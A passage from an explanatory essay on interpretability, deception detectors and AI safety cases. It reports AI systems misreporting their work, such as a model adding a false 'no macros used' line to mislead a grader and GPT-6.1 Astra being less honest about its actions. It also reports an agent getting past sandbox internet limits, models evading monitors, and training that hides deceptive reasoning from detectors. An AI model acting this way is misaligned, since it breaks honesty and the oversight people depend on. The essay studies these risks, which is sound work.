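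Smith and colleagues doubt that a lie in this scenario is strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The prompt gives the model an elaborate part to play, and an actor who lies on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. They found a similar problem with the MASK benchmark. In one prompt, a secret service agent has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if it were writing a short story, describing the agent's posture and voice between lines of dialogue. When the researchers asked it what job the author of a prompt like this probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher.

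Some apparent lies have other explanations. In one test, a user announces a harmful plan, says that the right answer to a question would help it succeed, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen so persistently that Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

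Their main argument follows from such cases. To check a deception detector, we need examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But we can't label an example as strategic deception without knowing what the model believes and wants, which is what we hoped the detector would tell us. Nearly all the available examples could instead be reflexes, role-play or changes of belief. So even if a working detector already exists, nobody could show that it works. A company would need strong evidence of that before it paused a product because of an alarm.

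A few confirmed natural cases would help test a detector, but they would leave its miss rate uncertain. A detector that misses about a quarter of such cases would still catch all of the first ten about 5% of the time.

Written reasoning can supply some labels, since it sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on these cases might just be recognising language about deception, and it could fail on a model that plans to deceive without writing the plan down.

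### How natural are planted goals?

Researchers can plant a goal in a model so that they know what an audit should find. Such audits are useful because they show which tools fail even under favourable conditions. But the researchers can't be sure that the model learned what they tried to plant. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so a planted goal may be only a reflex. Training on invented documents can change a model's beliefs, but it doesn't always, particularly if the claims are implausible. If the researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check for it by asking the model.

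One way round this is to choose beliefs that affect more than what a model says about them. For example, some of the secret-keeping models in the oracle tests denied knowing the user's gender, but their answers to other questions still fitted the gender they had learned to assume.

Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. Narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of a model, while a goal that developed over the whole of training could be more spread out. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, as with the secret-word models, where they made up 90% of it. On the other hand, many models with planted goals have been trained not to reveal them, while a model whose goal developed naturally might not have been.

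The 56 models give some idea of how much these choices matter. Every group had the same 14 behaviours, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model that developed a goal by itself would resemble, or whether it would be harder than all of them. A high score on models with planted behaviours is therefore a reason to try a tool, but a poor estimate of how often it would work on such a model.

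### What a model writes and what it leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A written plan to deceive somebody is usually the clearest evidence of intention we can get. In its reasoning, one of the saboteurs in Anthropic's audit wrote that it had a hidden goal to sabotage the company. It also considered refusing an unauthorised request, which on its own would have looked like good behaviour, so that people would trust it later.

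Written reasoning is useful partly because current models have trouble carrying out complicated plans without it, but a model can leave things out. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used macros (shortcuts in code) despite an instruction not to, and added a line to its script claiming that it had used none. Its written output gave no reason for this, but descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

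Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for similar gaps on a larger scale by checking whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. Their method detected suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never mentioned suspicion in writing. There was no independent record of what the model suspected, so the researchers varied things that should affect its suspicion. The measured suspicion generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of a test. These results support the method, but they don't show that a reading of 20% means the model is suspicious 20% of the time.

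Activations can also fail to show what is plainly in the text. On an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning revealed suspicion more often than the activations did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even tokens next to a written suspicion often showed no sign of it. The descriptions also invent details, so the researchers trust broad themes that recur over several tokens more than any particular claim.

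The timing of a thought can affect what we should conclude from it. In one test, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong result for a sum, 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only when it gave the answer. A detector that looked only for the concept of deception would have raised an alarm, but the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it answered, rather than planned to deceive anyone.

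Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings people can learn as much from a model's written reasoning as from an activation oracle. They expect oracles to be most useful when a model does much of its thinking without writing it down.

That may be happening more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

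The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't mean that the model is hiding a goal. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no evidence that it hides reasoning inside unrelated text. But when a model can control its reasoning better, a clean transcript is weaker evidence of good intentions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

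Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried most about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take this design further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

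### Do we need the mechanism, or only a reliable sign?

Police can interrogate suspects without understanding the brain, because people who lie are often under stress and stress has visible signs. An indicator of bad intentions in a model could likewise be useful without an understanding of how the model works. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their oracles trade an understanding of the mechanism for a simple way to ask questions.

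But the indicator has to depend on something that deceptive models share. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored replies, some of which are lies. No classifier trained on the inside of this table could recognise the next lie, because the entries have nothing in common. Real networks are surely more orderly, but it is an open question whether strategic deception always involves the same internal process. A habit of giving wrong answers and a plan to mislead someone may work very differently inside the network, even if both produce "Geneva".

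If we had hundreds of confirmed natural cases of strategic deception, we could test an indicator on them and rely on it without knowing why it worked. People could check early thermometers in melting ice and boiling water, but we have no comparable reference points for strategic deception. That makes it more important to explain why an indicator works, because the explanation could give us a reason to expect it to work on a kind of model we haven't seen.

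The explanation needn't cover the whole network. If researchers could show that a model cannot carry out a long plan without writing it down, they could rely on its written reasoning to reveal long plans, even if they understood little else about it. They would have to check this again for each new model, since Smith and colleagues expect models to do more of their thinking without words.

If we found the step at which the Geneva model discards "Bern" and showed that this step depends on the model's prediction of what we will conclude, we would have much stronger evidence of an intention than an alarm from a probe whose workings nobody understands. But if the model's goal consists of many separate reactions, there may be no such step. We would then have to infer the goal from the model's behavior in many situations, which becomes harder if the model can detect which of them are tests.

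## What should interpretability research aim for?

How much of a model researchers should try to explain depends partly on which kind of opacity they hope to remove. They don't need to know how a model writes sonnets to find out why it wrongly names Geneva as the Swiss capital. But some researchers think only a complete explanation of a model would justify trusting it.

### What would success look like?

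In the theory sense, the goal is an account of training that makes correct predictions. Simon and colleagues list seven things they want from learning mechanics. Most are ordinary goals for a physical theory, such as starting from first principles and making quantitative claims that simple experiments can check. They also want the theory to be useful, which for them includes helping people design datasets and providing a rigorous basis for safety work. Finally, they want its limits to be stated explicitly.

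They argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter. A recent proposal illustrates the problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. It favours setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is the loss in another form:

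$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a loss of 2 nats has a perplexity of 7.4, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A theory that connected loss to abilities would make a threshold based on them more meaningful, but it still wouldn't reveal a particular answer that a model was concealing, such as the one about Geneva.

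Regulators approve some medicines on the basis of trials, without a theory of how they work. Tr

ial results may be weaker evidence for a neural network because, unlike a medicine, it might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

A description of a model's computation succeeds in the mechanism sense if it predicts what happens when people change the input or remove part of the model, as the explanation of clock arithmetic does. With a similar explanation of a fault in a large model, a developer could repair the cause and check what else the repair affects. A regulator could investigate why an accident happened and require other developers to look for the same fault, as air accident investigators do.

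In the belief sense, any test that distinguishes sincere answers from insincere ones would also need a known error rate. The Geneva question is a harmless version of one that regulators already care about, which is whether a model that does badly on a test of weapons knowledge lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

### How much of a model should people try to understand?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, whose team trained the sparse transformers, argues that researchers should still pursue the most demanding goal, which is to understand networks completely. This understanding would help them in much the same way that knowing the cause of a bug helps programmers. Programmers who know the cause can fix the bug and predict where else it will appear, but if they only remove the symptom, the bug may come back in another form. Gao also thinks that researchers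 can measure their progress toward this goal by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether what remains still does the task.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott favor working from the top down, by studying patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, without explaining each neuron. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which people rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. They doubt that anyone could compress a large model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and they point out that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use.

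Their argument about compression is convincing if one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind, but weaker if people can consult it piece by piece. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, but engineers can find out why a valve failed. However, engineers designed those parts to affect one another in limited ways, and it's unclear how far the parts of a trained network are separated like this. Working from the top down also has a mixed record. In experiments with the MASK benchmark, which Hendrycks helped to create, pushing a model's activations towards honesty worked about as well as telling it to be honest.

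Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they propose to start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just asking the model. One of their examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often detected that it was being tested, so Anthropic's researchers suppressed the associated activations and checked whether it still behaved well. It misbehaved somewhat more often, which they learned without knowing how most of the model works.

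Earlier that year, Nanda had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no method then in sight, whether it examined a model's internals or its behaviour, would be reliable enough to rule out deception in a very capable system. Researchers who find no deception can't be sure their tools didn't miss it. He still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, because a deceptive model would then have to get past all of them.

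In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei sets a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, using something like a brain scan to look for tendencies to lie or seek power. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of models. That date looks optimistic given the results so far, since tools that read activations helped little in audits of 56 models with planted behaviours.

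Gao and Nanda disagree mostly about which research will produce useful results in time. Nanda's approach gives researchers quick feedback, but it needs tasks with known answers, which are scarce for hidden goals. Gao's approach could explain why a detector works, and so let researchers judge whether to trust it on goals they didn't plant, but the explanation might come too late. For the belief sense, the best target is probably a thorough explanation of just the part of a model that makes its answer differ from what it represents as true.

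### Would it help to know that a model is dangerous?

Yudkowsky argues in item 26 of his list that even successful interpretability research might not save anyone. If researchers could read a moderately capable system and saw that it was planning to kill people, one company might refuse to run it, but a competitor would build something similar two years later. He adds that knowing about the plan wouldn't let anyone build a more powerful system without one.

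One reply is that a clear finding could change what competitors and governments do. A 2026 case gives this some support, though the evidence was mostly behavioural. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the decision and suggested that Anthropic, which then had the lead, should hold back its own largest models until the end of the year unless somebody caught up.

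That condition is close to Yudkowsky's point, since each company's restraint depends on what the others do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause in training as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Common standards would reduce this disadvantage, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. These delays are much shorter than the two years in Yudkowsky's example, and it's unknown whether companies would stop for longer if they found a model with worse intentions.

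The other half of item 26 is about repair. Diagnosis can help people build a better model if they can trace a fault to its cause, as with the reward model's bias towards showy answers. OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further. But Yudkowsky worries about what happens when the next system is much more capable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts a milder version of this concern, warning that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

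So item 26 is a good argument that interpretability isn't sufficient. Detection can still be useful, because a developer who doesn't know about a fault has no reason to stop and doesn't know what to repair.

### What happens if developers train against a detector?

In item 27, Yudkowsky argues that training a model until a detector of bad thoughts no longer flags any partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

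Selection alone can have this effect. Suppose developers could choose from 1,000 finished models, 100 of which are scheming, and a detector catches 90 of the schemers with no false alarms. Discarding those 90 cuts the share of schemers from 10% to 1.1%. But the ten that remain are the ones the detector misses, so running it again would find nothing, however dangerous they are.

Training a model against the detector is riskier than using the detector to discard finished models. Discarding uses only one yes-or-no result per model, whereas gradient descent can use the detector's output to calculate how to adjust every weight at every step. If a small change to the weights would hide a thought from the detector, training can find that change as easily as one that removes the thought.

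Experiments since then have mostly supported Yudkowsky. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. In the same year, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector to help train language models. Some of the models learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of cases. Others became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or when the training kept the model close to its starting point. Developers can therefore reduce the risk described in item 27 through their choice of detector and training method, but nobody knows how good a detector would have to be for a much more capable model.

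A common reply is to keep detectors out of training and use them only for checking. Amodei compares interpretability to the test set in machine learning, the examples that developers hold back so that a model can't learn the answers. He warns against training on interpretability outputs or consulting them too often while adjusting a model, because each adjustment reveals a little about what the test can detect.

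Developers have adopted part of this advice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants to stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring. But it is hard to keep monitoring completely separate from training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI already runs classifiers on its models' activations at every generated token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is a sensible use of warnings, but a developer who keeps changing the run until the warnings stop is also selecting, more slowly, for whatever the monitors miss.

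### Which claims need evidence from inside the model?

Yudkowsky writes on MIRI's site that he doesn't care how anyone makes a powerful AI safe, so long as there is "justifiable cause to believe" that it won't kill everyone. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation try to justify this kind of belief in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to give such an argument for developing a system as well as for deploying it.

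In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats a full safety case as something to work towards, because new abilities bring complicated behaviour that makes it harder to argue that AI is safe than that an aircraft is. The guidelines include stress tests, attacks on the company's own sandboxes, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training stops.

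A safety case consists of many claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Can tests or containment support it? | What could evidence from inside the model add? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet during training | Yes, if skilled attackers fail to get out | Little |
| It rarely breaks rules in ordinary work | Yes, down to the rates that the number of trials can show | Signs of failures too rare to sample |
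| It lacks a dangerous skill | Only if it is doing its best | Signs that it has the skill and is holding back |
| People would notice if it misbehaved | Partly, by planting misbehaviour for the monitors to find | Plans that it leaves out of its written reasoning |
| It would behave the same if nobody were watching | Only if it can't tell tests from real use | Whether it suspects a test, and whether this changes what it does |
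| It has no harmful goal that it is waiting to act on | Hardly at all | Most of the evidence |

The first claim is about the sandbox, so it could be true of even a completely opaque model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Containment can fail. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. But engineers could find and close that gap without knowing anything about the model's intentions.

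Tests can support the second claim, and statistics can say how strongly. If a model behaves well in $n$ independent trials, then with 95% confidence its failure rate $p$ is below about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three million clean conversations would therefore put the rate below one in a million. A model that then has a billion conversations could still fail up to 1,000 times. The estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how a long-running model had failed during internal use in ways that none of the company's earlier tests had captured.

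The assumption that models behave in tests as they do in real use is harder to defend if they recognise tests, although recognising a test can make their behaviour better or worse. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which the company had not expected. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat informative. But a model trying to pass would presumably behave better in tests than in real use, and test scores alone can't show which kind of model one has.

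The last claim needs a detector whose error rate people know. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a detector misses 40% of such models and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.4}{0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.42\%$$

To reduce it to 0.01%, the detector could miss only about 1% of models with hidden goals. By the same rule of three, we would have to test the detector on about 300 confirmed cases without a miss to be confident that it is this good. Nobody has 300 natural cases, and models with planted goals would be valid test cases only if natural goals look similar to planted ones inside a network.

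For now, a developer can't honestly include the last claim in a safety case, but can substitute a weaker one, for example that the model couldn't do serious damage from inside its sandbox even if it had such a goal. The weaker claim works best during training. Once deployed, a model needs access to customers' files and tools, and OpenAI accepts that alignment then becomes more important. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out deployment, where internal evidence would matter most.

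thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like an incident to count as soon as a model intends or attempts something, even if it gives up for strategic reasons. That is a reasonable request, but if the model never wrote the intention down, people could find it only by reading the activations.

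### What should one say instead of "AI is opaque"?

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion: "Defendants admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works." Like the claim that AI is opaque, this statement is true in several senses that don't support the same conclusion.

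If the motion means that nobody has a complete theory of deep learning, the makers of some medicines could say something similar about their products. If it means that nobody can follow the computation behind each answer, that is more concerning, because OpenAI may be unable to find the cause of a harmful reply. It could also mean that OpenAI can't tell what goals drive its models' behavior. WLRN says that the sentence referred to comments by Sam Altman and other technology leaders that AI is advancing so fast that countries need to work together on safety. That claim is about the pace of development, and could be true even of a technology that people understood perfectly.

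The motion also relies on a different kind of ignorance, about what the systems did. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. A company can discover what its agents did by keeping better logs and checking them sooner, without interpreting their weights.

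An outside expert could check the logs, but even an independent approver couldn't read a model's intentions from its weights. A reader who saw only the bare sentence might wrongly conclude that OpenAI has neglected to learn those intentions when an expert could find them out. A court that wanted assurance about hidden goals would have to ask for limits on what the models can access, or for a pause until better methods exist.

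According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the motion also quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI shouldn't train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. This standard is easier to argue about because it specifies what the developer must show. One could restate the complaint in the same way: "OpenAI can record everything its models compute, but it can't yet tell from those records whether a model would follow its instructions if it thought nobody was checking." Someone could dispute that claim by producing a method that works.

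Anyone who calls a model opaque should therefore say which model they mean, what can't be found out about it, and by whom. It also helps to say what decision depends on the answer. For the model that names Geneva, "its weights are opaque" could become "we can see that it answers 'Geneva', but we have no reliable way to tell whether it represents that answer as false". The same precision helps in answering the opposite claim, that a network is transparent because anyone with the file can read every weight.
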